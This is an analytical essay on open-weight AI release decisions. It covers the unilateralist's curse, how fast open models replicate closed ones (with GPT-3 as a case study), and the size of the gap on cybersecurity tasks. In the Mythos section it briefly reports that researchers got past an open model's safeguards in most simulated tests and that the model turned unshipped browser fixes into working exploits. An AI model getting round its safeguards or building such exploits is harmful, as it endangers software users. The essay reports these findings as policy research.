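The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. If many people bid for an oil field of uncertain size, the winner is probably whoever overestimated it most, and so probably pays too much. A sensible bidder therefore offers less than its own estimate suggests, based on what the field is likely to be worth if its bid turns out to be the highest.

A developer can do the same by releasing only if its estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. They assume that the true values of initiatives also follow a standard normal distribution, so good and bad initiatives are equally common, and that everyone knows the number of agents and uses the same rule.

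The case of two developers shows where the threshold comes from. If a developer's estimate is 0.54, its best guess from that estimate alone should be half as much, 0.27, because values near zero are more common than high ones. But its decision matters only if the other developer holds back, which means that the other's estimate was below 0.54. Given this, its best guess falls to zero, so a developer should release only if its estimate is above 0.54.

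With four developers and a threshold of 1, the chance that somebody releases a model with a V* of −1 falls from 50% to 9%. The drawback is that a release worth +1 goes ahead 94% of the time instead of almost always. These figures depend on the assumptions, and no real developer can score a release on such a scale. But in real decisions, a developer should still demand stronger evidence of benefit when many others could release the same thing.

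### Deliberating, adjusting and deferring

Raising the threshold is one way to follow what Bostrom and colleagues call the principle of conformity. Under this principle, when any one of several people acting for the common good could act alone, each should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. Bostrom and colleagues describe three general ways to do this: talking to the others, adjusting one's own estimate, and letting the group decide.

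Talking works if people disagree because they know different things. In one small example, Leahy decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2 after discussing it with OpenAI and Shlegeris. OpenAI also tried to organise such discussions more widely. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI co-hosted a discussion of publication norms with the Partnership on AI in March 2019 and began a joint project on them in June. But developers may not know who else has an equivalent model, and the details they would need to share may be dangerous. OpenAI found that each additional partner with private access to a model makes a leak or hack more likely. People can also still disagree after sharing everything they know.

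A developer can adjust its estimate without talking to anyone, as in the threshold calculation. In theory, discussion should produce the same result. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same assumptions and know one another's conclusions and rationality. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that this helps much in practice, because real people start from different assumptions and can't do the calculations.

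Deferring to the group requires less of people's reasoning, because they can "comply in action, defy in thought", keeping their own opinion while leaving the decision to the group. Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the curse, since the tallest person is no more likely to be an optimist than anyone else. A majority vote is better because it also corrects individual mistakes. With five developers and a V* of −1, at least three would have to be wrong at once for the vote to approve the release. The chance of a mistaken release is then about 3%, compared with 58% when each developer acts alone. If a vote is impractical, a developer can imagine one and release only if it thinks most of the others would approve.

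A large group of American microbiologists managed something like this in 1974, when they agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. AI developers might find it harder. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) notes that norms for releasing models require coordination, and that open-source developers may choose to ignore them. Laws can bind developers who would ignore a norm, but only within one country. As Bostrom and colleagues point out, the curse then reappears among governments, because the one with the most favourable view of the technology is the most likely to allow it.

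### What a developer can infer from its rivals

Suppose that ten developers have equivalent models and that releasing one would be harmful, with a V* of −1. Each developer can correctly say that at least one of the other nine will probably release, since the chance of that is 79%. If the release were good, with a V* of +1, the chance would be almost 100%. Because somebody else will probably release in either case, the prediction is very weak evidence about whether releasing is a good idea. Its truth depends mainly on how many developers are deciding and how large their errors are.

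If another developer is certain to release at the same time, a developer's own choice makes little difference, and the curse hardly matters. The choice matters most when nobody else would release, which in the model of the curse happens only when every other developer has judged the release harmful. A developer that says "someone else will do it anyway" is reasoning from the case in which its decision is unimportant. It should instead decide by imagining that it is the only one willing to release, even though that case is rare.

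Actual restraint by rivals can be strong evidence against a release. Suppose a developer knows that the value of a release is either +1 or −1 and initially thinks the two equally likely. It then estimates the value at +1, which is evidence for +1 by about 7 to 1. Four rivals with equivalent models have each considered releasing and decided against it. If they judged independently, all four would hold back about 50% of the time if the true value were −1, but only about 0.06% of the time if it were +1. Their restraint is therefore evidence for −1 by about 800 to 1, which outweighs the developer's own estimate.

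If all four had followed the same adviser, they would count as one opinion, which favours −1 by only about 5 to 1. The developer's own estimate would then narrowly outweigh them. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the idea, makes this point using the example of a guru followed by 90% of the population. Whatever the guru believes looks like a majority view, but ten people from different schools who still agree may have better evidence. AI laboratories read the same research and hire from one another, so if five of them hold back, their decisions should probably count as fewer than five independent opinions.

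Rivals' restraint is also evidence that a release would be harmful only if they held back because they feared harm. Hugging Face and AI21 both showed restraint over GPT-2 without concluding that a release would do more harm than good. Companies that sell access to their models also have a commercial reason to keep them closed, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* attributes the restrictions at some large laboratories to both competition and fear of misuse. A group that could not afford to train an equivalent model has made no judgement about releasing one.

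The rivals must also be holding back an equivalent model. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, the model scored close to two closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on popular benchmarks. But The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that an independent British test found its cybersecurity abilities lagged far behind those of the leading models. If Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their weights private because of what their models could do in cyberattacks, their decisions were weak evidence that releasing Kimi K3 was dangerous.

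Other restraint goes unnoticed. In 2001 Australian researchers published their discovery that adding one gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, let the virus kill vaccinated mice. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) write in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that stories then circulated about other researchers who had obtained surprising and potentially dangerous results, thrown out their virus stocks and published nothing. Anyone who counted only publications would have concluded that biologists always publish. Likewise, few outsiders would have known how many groups had replicated GPT-2 without releasing it if OpenAI had not mentioned them. A developer's rivals may therefore have held back a model without the developer hearing about it.

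### Rational agents and silence

In the basic model, each developer acts on its own estimate and learns nothing from the fact that nobody else has released. One objection is that an intelligent developer would see that its choice matters only if all the others hold back, infer that they have seen something it missed, and hold back too.

However, if every developer reasons this way, each holds back regardless of its own estimate. The others' restraint then provides no information, so each developer might as well follow its own estimate, and the same reasoning starts again. Restraint is also weaker evidence when developers are cautious. If the four rivals in the earlier example had used a cautious threshold of 1, their holding back would favour −1 by about 15 to 1 instead of 800 to 1, because they would often have held back even from a good release.

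Agents can reduce the risk of a harmful release by acting on a favourable signal only some of the time. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each agent sees a red or a green light, and a green light is right only 75% of the time. Suppose there are ten agents, good and bad releases are equally common, and the good ones help as much as the bad ones harm. If every agent who sees green releases the model, a harmful release goes ahead 94% of the time. The best rule for all of them to follow is to release on green with a probability of about 22%. A harmful release then goes ahead 43% of the time and a good one 83%. With a hundred agents, the best probability falls to about 2%, but the chance of a harmful release is nearly the same, at about 42%.

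So a mistake is nearly certain in large groups only if people fail to take account of one another, which limits the original result. The problem remains, though, because 43% is still a lot of harmful releases, and a laboratory is unlikely to leave a decision about its main product to chance.

Experiments suggest that people often fail to make even the simpler adjustment. In one bidding experiment that Charles Holt and Roger Sherman published in 1994, the average bid was 3.78, although fully rational bidders would have offered about 3.0. In a version without a winner's curse, the average was 2.03, close to the rational bid of 2.0, so the participants were not just bidding recklessly. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) shows that a theory in which bidders neglect what winning implies fits these results much better than one in which they are fully rational. Companies may do better because they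 can hire people to study the decision, but many release decisions are new to everyone involved.

### Votes and vetoes

The opposite problem arises when every member of a group can block a project. The most pessimistic member then decides, and good projects fail too often. The mathematics is the same with the signs reversed, so if five people each hold a veto, a project worth +1 fails 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

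If the norm were that nobody should release a model when any competent rival objects, the problem would change from too many harmful releases to too few good ones. Blocking a release can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders who both look for substitutes when a developer withholds its weights. If the attackers find substitutes faster, withholding gives them an advantage. In Commey's baseline, attackers take about 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43, but those figures are assumptions. A release could also still be harmful overall if it helped opportunistic criminals who had no substitute. Even so, the possibility that withholding favors attackers is a good reason to prefer a majority vote to a veto.

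A vote raises the question of who should take part. The developers that could release the model are fairly easy to identify, but counting only them favours release, because it leaves out organisations that chose not to build such a model because they thought it was a bad idea. It also leaves out millions of other people who may be affected. But outsiders may be unable to judge a dangerous discovery without learning what it is, and by then it is no longer secret. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that it may be fair to exclude a participant that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result, since, unlike the others, it isn't giving up any of its freedom to act.

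The result of a vote on whether to release something can depend on who votes. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with the clearance to read them presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have gone against it, though a vote that included the American public might well have approved. Supporters of open weights could similarly argue that a vote among the few companies with the most powerful models would leave out the students, small businesses and foreign governments that would benefit most from a release.

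Bostrom and colleagues raise a related worry that the principle could help groups that are already too powerful. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. If the bosses believed they were serving the common good and learned to defer to one another, the cartel would last longer and everyone else would suffer. An agreement among leading AI companies to withhold their weights could also protect their sales, which is a reason to have someone else supervise it.

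### Would conformity have served history well?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record gives their principle only mixed support. Unilateral action has sometimes been disastrous. In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and had not. But much progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them, and Bostrom and colleagues found it "embarrassing" that their principle seemed to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church.

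They offer several replies. People may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. The successes may also have been lucky. If most unilateral acts were in effect bets on the benefits of science, they amounted to one large bet, which happened to succeed. Or earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. If so, applying the principle today makes sense only if people have since become less deferential. They think scientists probably have, because scientists now win prizes for being first.

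*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes this, arguing that dissenters still face lawsuits, lost funding and social pressure, and that a blanket principle of conformity would slow progress everywhere. Where special caution is needed, as with weapons, it recommends arguing from the specific harm instead of a general rule. This is persuasive for most research, where others can correct a mistaken result later, but less persuasive for a step that nobody can reverse.

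In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues that institutions often make individual optimism harmless, and that the curse matters where this protection is missing. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, even if rivals have rejected it, because years of trials will catch most dangers. Entrepreneurs can pursue ideas that almost everyone thinks worthless because most of the failures hurt only themselves and their investors. Armstrong lists three areas that lack such protection: small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong put future AI in all three, but not the AI of 2016.

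By this test, openly releasing a model is like selling the malaria drug without trials, because nobody can withdraw the model later. Staged release partly makes up for this by letting a developer observe a smaller model first. If a model is similar to those already in wide use, experience with them provides much of the protection, and the curse is a weak objection. It is a much stronger objection if the model has a new and dangerous ability.

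### Developers who want different things

This reasoning assumes that developers are all estimating the same thing, the value of a release to everyone. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) points out that some disagreements about publishing AI research come from values, since some researchers regard openness as a fundamental good. Two developers can agree on every fact and still choose differently if one puts more weight on openness and the other on safety. The one that releases need not have made a mistake, and averaging their estimates would not give a true answer. A vote could still be a fair way to settle such a disagreement, but the reason would be that people have a right to a say in what affects them, not that the majority is more likely to be correct.

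Profit is a larger departure from the model. Commey represents a private laboratory as maximising its profit minus the share of the resulting harm that it bears or cares about. Say a release would earn a company 10 and do 40 of harm to others, and the company takes account of a fifth of that harm. It subtracts 8 from 10 and goes ahead with the release. Its estimate of the harm is exactly right, so better information would not change its decision. It would hold back if it had to bear more than a quarter of the harm, for example because victims could sue.

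Moonshot had an ordinary commercial reason to publish the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines. Moonshot may also have believed that the release was good for the world, but it had a reason to go ahead whether or not it believed this.

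Bostrom and colleagues note that self-interested agents may harm others by doing what benefits themselves, and may also overestimate that benefit. When many companies are deciding whether to release a model, the one that does is likely to be unusually hopeful about its profits, unusually indifferent to the harm, or both. This makes the prediction that someone will release it even more reliable, but it also makes appeals to conformity less likely to prevent the release, because such appeals are aimed only at people who are trying to serve the common good.

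## Can replication times test the claim?

Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity helps explain why somebody is likely to release a strong open model, but not how long the world would otherwise wait for one. The inevitability argument depends on this counterfactual delay, which is how long an equivalent model would have taken to appear without the first release. For past models, researchers can count the months until another developer released an equivalent, but this observed gap can differ from the counterfactual delay by a year or more in either direction.

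A fair test needs a definition of "equivalent" fixed in advance. It also needs the date when people could get the equivalent model's weights, which may be long after the model was built, and an estimate of what other developers would have done without the first release.

### Which model counts, and from which date

The length of a gap depends heavily on how one compares the models, so somebody who picks the measure after seeing the results can halve or double it. In 2026 open models trailed closed ones by about four months on a broad index of ability but by six to seven months in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?* compares models across 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Leading Chinese laboratories may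 concentrate slightly more on benchmarks than leading American ones because they want to seem close behind, according to Interconnects, which also considers their models genuinely strong. For somebody worried about cyberattacks, the cybersecurity figure is the relevant one.

Size is an especially poor measure. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) mentions in a footnote that Meta had already released a model with 1.1 trillion parameters before it shared OPT-175B, its model of GPT-3's size. The earlier model had six times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it was "sparse", meaning it used only part of its network for each word. Going by parameters alone would therefore date an open equivalent of GPT-3 too early.

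Dates can also mislead. Commey recommends recording four dates for each model: when the developer announced it, when customers could use it on the developer's servers, when the weights came out, and when a particular kind of user could run them. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after the announcement, but a small hospital without suitable hardware might have to wait much longer for a version it could use.

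### When the first model helps to produce the second

A new model can help rivals build an equivalent. They learn from the publicity that such a model is possible and worth paying for, and they learn from a paper roughly how to build it. Code saves them months of engineering, and they can use the model's answers as training data. Academic researchers built RoseTTAFold within about seven months of DeepMind's first presentation of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, but they drew on ideas from that presentation. In such cases, the observed gap is shorter than the time rivals would have needed if the first developer had kept quiet.

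Whether a replication time is a fair estimate of how soon an equivalent model would have appeared anyway depends on the release decision. Suppose a company sells access to a model, and a rival trains an open equivalent on the model's answers within five months. If the company is deciding whether to publish the weights as well, five months is the right estimate, because the rival can train on the answers either way. If the company is deciding whether to let the public use the model at all, five months is too short, because without public access the rival would not have the answers to train on.

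Once a developer has released its weights, the observed gap can be shorter or longer than the counterfactual delay. Suppose laboratory A releases a model in January, and laboratory B had planned to release an equivalent in June, so the counterfactual delay is five months. If B learns enough from A's weights to finish in March, the observed gap is two months. If B drops its plan because A's model is free, and laboratory C releases the next equivalent the following February, the observed gap is thirteen months.

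A model adapted from A's weights is not evidence that someone else would have released a similar model anyway. A company that downloads the weights, trains them a little further and publishes the result can match A's model within days, but only because A released them. Testing the claim fairly means counting only models that another developer trained independently, and checking whether that developer had started before A's model came out.

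Models whose developers kept the weights private are a cleaner test. For these models, the time until an open equivalent appears, given whatever else the developer published or sold, is what the inevitability argument is meant to predict.

### Models that nobody matched

A list of well-known replications will make the usual gap between a model and its replication look too short, because people write about replications and have little to report when nobody matches a withheld model. Leaving out recent models that have not yet been replicated causes a similar error. If a company announced a closed model three months ago and no open equivalent has appeared, the gap is at least three months and could turn out to be thirty. Excluding such cases shortens the estimate because the recent models that remain are the ones that were replicated quickly.

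Suppose ten closed models were all announced a year ago. Other developers have released open equivalents of four, after six months on average, and nobody has matched the other six. Averaging only the four matched models gives a wait of six months. But the ten models together have spent 4 × 6 + 6 × 12 = 96 months without an open equivalent, and only four equivalents appeared in that time. At that rate, the expected wait is 24 months. The rate may change, because training gets cheaper and interest in old models fades, but a calculation that ignores the six unmatched models will underestimate the wait.

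### Cottier's study of GPT-3

GPT-3 is a good test case because OpenAI published a paper about it in May 2020 and then sold access, but never released the weights. In 2022 Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how models like it spread between developers, and Rethink Priorities published the results as *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts, of whom about 17 had experience developing large language models and the rest worked on AI governance.

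Cottier found candidates mainly by searching a database for language models that took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. As he explains in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he left out sparse models and added others that people told him about. Seven of his nine models counted as "GPT-3-like". The other two were weaker: EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model and PanGu-α, from a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei. Including them was a sensible way to avoid studying only successes, though he could still study only projects that somebody had made public.

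Cottier counted a new model as a replication only if it had the same design as the original and came within 2% of its scores on the same benchmarks. He admits the 2% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. He also warns that many of his numbers could be wrong by a large factor, and that many of his main conclusions depend more on reasoning and intuition than on hard evidence.

DeepMind's Gopher was the first model to outperform GPT-3. DeepMind finished training it in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not release the weights and did not publish a paper about it for another year. The two papers are therefore about a year and a half apart. The gap between the dates when training ended is about fourteen months, based on Cottier's best guess that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. None of these intervals measures how long the public waited for weights.

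That wait lasted until May 2022, 23 months after the paper, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it. By then developers including Naver in South Korea, AI21 in Israel, Baidu in China and Google had built at least nine other GPT-3-like models, but none had made the weights widely accessible. The claim that others could build an equivalent was thus correct within a year, but none of them released one for almost another year.

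Even 23 months may be too short an estimate, because Meta's OPT-175B was not clearly equivalent to GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues tested it on sixteen language tasks. With no worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks, did worse on three and gave erratic results on the other three. With one or a few examples, its average score was lower than GPT-3's. Cottier calculated that it was about 2% less accurate on fourteen benchmarks, which only just met his threshold. In January 2023 he added a note that, based on what had been learned since, OPT-175B was very likely significantly less capable overall.

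A month later, Yang (2023) argued in *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* that neither OPT-175B nor BLOOM, the open model from the BigScience collaboration, had matched the results in OpenAI's paper. Yang suspects that this was partly due to the training data. OpenAI had used a classifier to filter out low-quality text, while Meta and BigScience had not, and OpenAI never published exactly how it prepared the data. If Yang is right, OpenAI's paper left out some of what a rival needed to reproduce its results.

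Later the same month Meta announced a much smaller model that, according to *LLaMA* (2023), outperformed GPT-3 with only 13 billion parameters. The candidates for the first equivalent therefore cover more than two years:

| Model | Months after the GPT-3 paper | Who could get the weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 7 | Nobody outside DeepMind | Better |
| OPT-175B | 23 | Researchers whom Meta approved | Close on some benchmarks, probably weaker overall |
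| BLOOM | 25 | Anyone | Weaker, in Yang's view |
| LLaMA-13B | 33 | Approved researchers, then anyone after the leak | Better, in Meta's tests |

If "equivalent" means at least as good, and "openly available" means anyone can download the model, the wait was probably closer to 33 months than to 23. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that there was no model that anyone could immediately download and that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

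### Why six months and 23 months can both be right

Cottier also considered what would have happened if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor its earlier paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data, parameters and computing. He estimated that another developer would have needed about six months to discover the scaling laws or build a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

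The six-month figure estimates how long the idea would have stayed secret. The 23 months also include the time somebody took to decide to pay for a copy, build it and share it. A laboratory deciding whether to publish a paper about a new kind of model should therefore use the six-month figure. If it has already published the paper and is deciding whether to release the weights, the 23 months are more relevant, because they show what happened when OpenAI made that choice. Using the six-month figure to defend a release of weights would understate the wait by at least 17 months.

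The six-month estimate is much less certain than the 23-month observation. Cottier first estimated how much earlier GPT-3 had arrived than experts would have expected. The trend in computing used for training suggested 25 months, but only 2 once he allowed for leading models often exceeding the trend. He based a third estimate, 12 months, on one researcher's remark that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories forward by about a year. He weighted these estimates at 30%, 50% and 20% respectively, for an average of 11 months. He then cut that to six, partly because a former Google engineer had told him that GPT-3 was impressive but not surprising.

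A six-month wait without the papers also looks odd because DeepMind needed seven months with them. The estimate makes more sense as the time GPT-3 saved its rivals, which is how Cottier arrived at it. On that reading, DeepMind would have finished Gopher about thirteen months after May 2020 instead of seven. DeepMind had started building larger language models before the GPT-3 paper came out, but Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's developers, told Cottier that GPT-3 gave the work an extra push. Nobody else announced a comparable model until Naver did in May 2021. A year is more than enough time to develop such a model, so Cottier inferred that Naver's project and the later ones probably started after the GPT-3 paper came out.

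OpenAI's paper helped Meta too. Zhang and colleagues largely copied GPT-3's published design and settings, and trained partly on a collection of text EleutherAI had assembled for its own replication. Cottier estimates that publishing all of a model's settings reduces the computing a rival needs by about 8%. If OpenAI had published nothing, the wait for open weights would probably have been longer than 23 months. Adding the full six months would give 29, but the true figure could be lower because training was also getting cheaper for reasons unrelated to OpenAI. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million and OPT-175B's cost $1.7 million. Much of the difference came from better chips.

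BigScience published BLOOM about two months after Meta shared OPT-175B. Meta noted in its own paper that BigScience was already working on the model, so Meta's release did not cause it. If Meta had withheld OPT-175B, researchers would have waited perhaps two months longer to download something roughly similar. Meta could therefore have made the inevitability argument fairly convincingly in May 2022, while OpenAI could not have done so about similar weights in May 2020. The counterfactual delay depends on the developer and the date, and it is usually longest for the first developer to build a model.

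### EleutherAI's forecast

EleutherAI's 2021 essay relied on OpenAI's estimate of a six-month lead at best. That was nearly right for how long a rival would take to build a better model in private, which DeepMind did in seven months. But the public waited about four times as long as estimated for an open equivalent, or longer if OPT-175B doesn't count. A year had already passed without one when EleutherAI published the essay.

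The six models that EleutherAI listed as signs of rapid copying are also weaker evidence than they look. Two of them, NVIDIA's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, came out before GPT-3 and had less than a tenth of its parameters. Cottier judged PanGu-α clearly less capable than GPT-3, and was only 50% confident that Naver's HyperCLOVA was as good. The list shows that many companies were interested in large language models, but not that they had caught up or would share their models.

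EleutherAI's claim that the paper had done more than 99% of the damage fits some developers much better than others. Cottier concluded that DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, and lacked only the knowledge of how useful such a model would be, which the paper provided. For almost everyone else, the biggest obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of that size. He was 85% confident that in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model of its kind had come from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one.

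Releasing weights removes most of that obstacle. Cottier estimated that somebody who had downloaded BLOOM could produce 150 million words in a day for about $240 in computing. The person would need some training in machine learning and perhaps three months to set it up. Meta's effort to build OPT-175B, including failed attempts and experiments, used about $6 million of computing. Published weights therefore help people who can spend hundreds of dollars but not the millions needed to build a similar model from a paper. EleutherAI's 99% could still be right if nearly all the harm comes from rich governments and companies, but the spread of GPT-3-like models doesn't support the idea that weights add little for anyone else.

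Some of the people involved thought an open GPT-3 could have arrived sooner. Sid Black, who did the most work on EleutherAI's 20-billion-parameter model, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if its cloud provider, CoreWeave, had offered more chips. After reading a sceptical draft by Cottier, Black put the chance that the group had the necessary skill at 40% to 50%. Cottier still thought this too high, because larger models bring unforeseen problems. Meta's experience training OPT-175B lends his view some support. Over two months, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines.

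Even if Black was right, the result hardly looks inevitable. An open GPT-3 might have appeared a few months earlier, but only if one cloud company had been willing and able to supply more chips to a group of volunteers. The wait would have been longer if Meta had decided not to share its model and the French state had not paid for BLOOM's computing.

GPT-3 is only one case, and its high cost probably made it unusually slow to replicate. OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and less than five months later Stability AI and its partners released the weights of Stable Diffusion, which many people considered comparable. By Cottier's rough calculation, Stable Diffusion was about 36 times cheaper to train than GPT-3. GPT-2, which the Brown students copied in six months, was even cheaper. A laboratory that wants to forecast how much later someone else would release a comparable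 model should therefore start with past models that were about as expensive for its rivals to train as its own would be, and then ask which of the rivals who can afford to train one have a reason to give it away.

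## How quickly have open equivalents appeared since 2022?

Open equivalents have arrived much faster since GPT-3. The public waited at least 23 months for weights comparable to GPT-3's and 14 to 16 months for GPT-4's, but only four to nine months for equivalents of two of the most important closed models since then. When one company published the best open model, another published one at least as good even sooner, about two months later on average.

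### Four landmark models

The table lists four models whose developers kept the weights private, along with the strongest candidates for the first open equivalent of each. Three of the four have two candidates because different tests of equivalence give different dates.

| Closed model | Open candidate | Weights published | Wait | Basis for calling them equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (April 2022) | Stable Diffusion | August 2022 | Under 5 months | Users' impressions |
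| GPT-4 (March 2023) | DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 14 months | Near-tie on a broad index |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months | Higher score on the same index |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4 months | Equal score on another broad index |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 8.5 months | A set of reasoning benchmarks |
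| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Nearly 5 months | Anthropic's assessment |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 7 months | Simulated cyberattacks, compared with a later Mythos model |

The GPT-4 dates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 and GPT-4 scored 126, but Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as having caught up because a difference that small could be noise. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released two months after DeepSeek-V2, scored 128.

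Llama 3.1 405B was also nearly level with the newest closed models. Epoch rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released only a month earlier. Llama arrived 16 months after GPT-4 yet was only one month behind the leading models, because they had hardly improved in between. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that OpenAI had spent this period making GPT-4 cheaper and faster, not smarter. The one-month lag is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to catch up with a large advance.

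OpenAI made such an advance with o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind, which is exactly the time between the releases of o1-preview and R1. Cloutier and colleagues used harder reasoning problems, found R1 12 points short, and concluded that only the improved version of May 2025 closed the gap. On Epoch's index, the May version scores 142.2 and the full o1, released in December 2024, scores 142.8, which broadly supports the later date.

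### The case of Mythos

Mythos is the best recent test because Anthropic restricted it out of fear of misuse. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) dates the announcement of Mythos Preview to 7 April 2026. Only selected defenders could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Another closed model came close to Mythos Preview within weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in 3. Some early comparisons overstated how close GPT-5.5 was, though. Epoch AI later explained that several had used an older version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum, and that Mythos Preview was much better on harder tests of building exploits, the programs that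 take advantage of a software flaw.

The first open candidate was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Zhipu held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu then published them. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

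Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in this comparison, and other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 was not quite equal to Mythos Preview. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has a stronger claim to be an open equivalent. Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first open model to reach the level of Mythos 5, which dates from June. If Mythos 5 was at least as capable as the April preview, open weights of that quality appeared within seven months of the preview.

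Defenders used some of this time. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maintainers fix it and users install the fix. In October, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model reverse-engineered them to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each. The delay therefore helped defenders, but less than the number of discovered flaws suggests.

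### Why the averages differ

Averages over many models are less prone to selection than a handful of landmark cases, but they range from three months to ten.

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch drew one line through the best scores of closed models over time and another through the best scores of open models. It measured how many months apart the lines were at each level of ability reached since January 2023. The average gap was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, though Epoch gave it as about three months in its headline.

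For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day of the year and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The gap averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations, which is a generous threshold. If the open model must have the higher score, the average gap rises to six months.

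A rough calculation supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in early 2026, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because Epoch changed its method between the two estimates.

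The choice of test matters at least as much. In the comparison across 17 benchmarks, the lag was eight to ten months on private tests but only four to six on public ones, probably because open developers practise more for the public ones. Open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch's test of furniture assembly from photographs, which developers are unlikely to have practised for. The longer figures are probably a better guide to what a model can do on unfamiliar work.

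Estimates of the lag in cybersecurity agree fairly well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Barry's figure is six to seven months. The Decoder reports that the firm Lyptus Research puts it at 5.7 months. Lyptus measures a model by how long the attacks it can carry out would take a human expert. That time has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model can manage attacks that would take an expert about half as long as those the best closed model can manage at the same date.

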